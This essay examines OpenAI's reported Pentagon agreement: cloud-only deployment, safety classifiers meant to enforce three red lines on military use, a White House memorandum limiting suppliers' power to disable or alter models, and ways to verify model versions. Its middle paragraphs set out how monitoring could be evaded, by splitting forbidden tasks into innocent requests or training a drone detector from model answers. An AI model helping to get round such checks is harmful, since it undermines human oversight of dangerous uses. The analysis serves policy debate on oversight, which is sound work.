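OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that OpenAI's models will run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as drones, and that the company will operate its own safety software. It says this arrangement will let OpenAI "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, the three red lines bar the Pentagon from using the technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

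The claim is strong on which model is running. If OpenAI controls the software and keeps the weights, it knows which model answers each request, and no drone should carry a copy. The claim is weaker on how the model is used. The safety software includes classifiers, programs that check for forbidden requests. They can check a question and its answer, but these may not show the purpose. An officer who asks a model to find vehicles in a satellite image may be planning a rescue or an air strike. Someone could also split a forbidden task into several innocent-looking requests, or use the model's answers to train a small detector for a drone.

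Classifiers also make mistakes. Suppose officers send a million requests a day, ten of which cross a red line, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of forbidden requests but wrongly flags 1 per cent of permitted ones. It would raise about 10,000 alarms a day, but only nine or ten would be real. OpenAI's cleared staff would have to identify those, perhaps without knowing the mission.

Tom's Hardware called the conditions the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI "functionally identical" to those it had refused from Anthropic. The contract language OpenAI published makes this less clear, because it allows use for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. If a limit on weapons comes from Pentagon policy, such as Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon can change it.

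### Who may change or switch off a model

A June White House memorandum states that no company should be able to prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, including as subcontractors, although agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. The policy is based on soldiers' need to know that their tools will work in a war. CSIS similarly argues that the government should own the software that coordinates drones, so that a chief executive cannot take it away.

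Critics see the memorandum as removing a check on the government. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US civil liberties group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. A supplier that discovers a forbidden use but cannot switch off its model can complain, go to court or decline to renew the contract, all of which take time.

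The memorandum is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's terms. It restricts a company's power to interfere, but a classifier that blocks a request prevents the use of the system, at least for that request, and OpenAI says it will update its classifiers. The government could approve this in advance. Otherwise the two sides would have to agree that the classifiers only observe and report, which the memorandum does not forbid.

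The rule against unapproved changes is useful to the force regardless of the merits of the rest. A supplier that runs a model remotely can replace the weights overnight without changing the model's name, and the officers who use it may not notice. The force could require the supplier to declare a hash for each version, but it would have to rely on the supplier's word or on attestation by the server. It could also send the same test questions every day and look for statistical changes in the answers. The memorandum called for defence and intelligence agencies to submit standard test methods by early October, including some for "conformity verification". If these cover remote models, they could give the force a regular way to check its supplier.

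Even if a supplier and an armed force agreed on all of this, they would find it hard to check from a data centre whether a model is directing an autonomous weapon, which is one of OpenAI's red lines. That depends on whether a person or the drone's own computer gives the order to fire once the target's coordinates arrive. The requests to the model and its answers could be the same in both cases.
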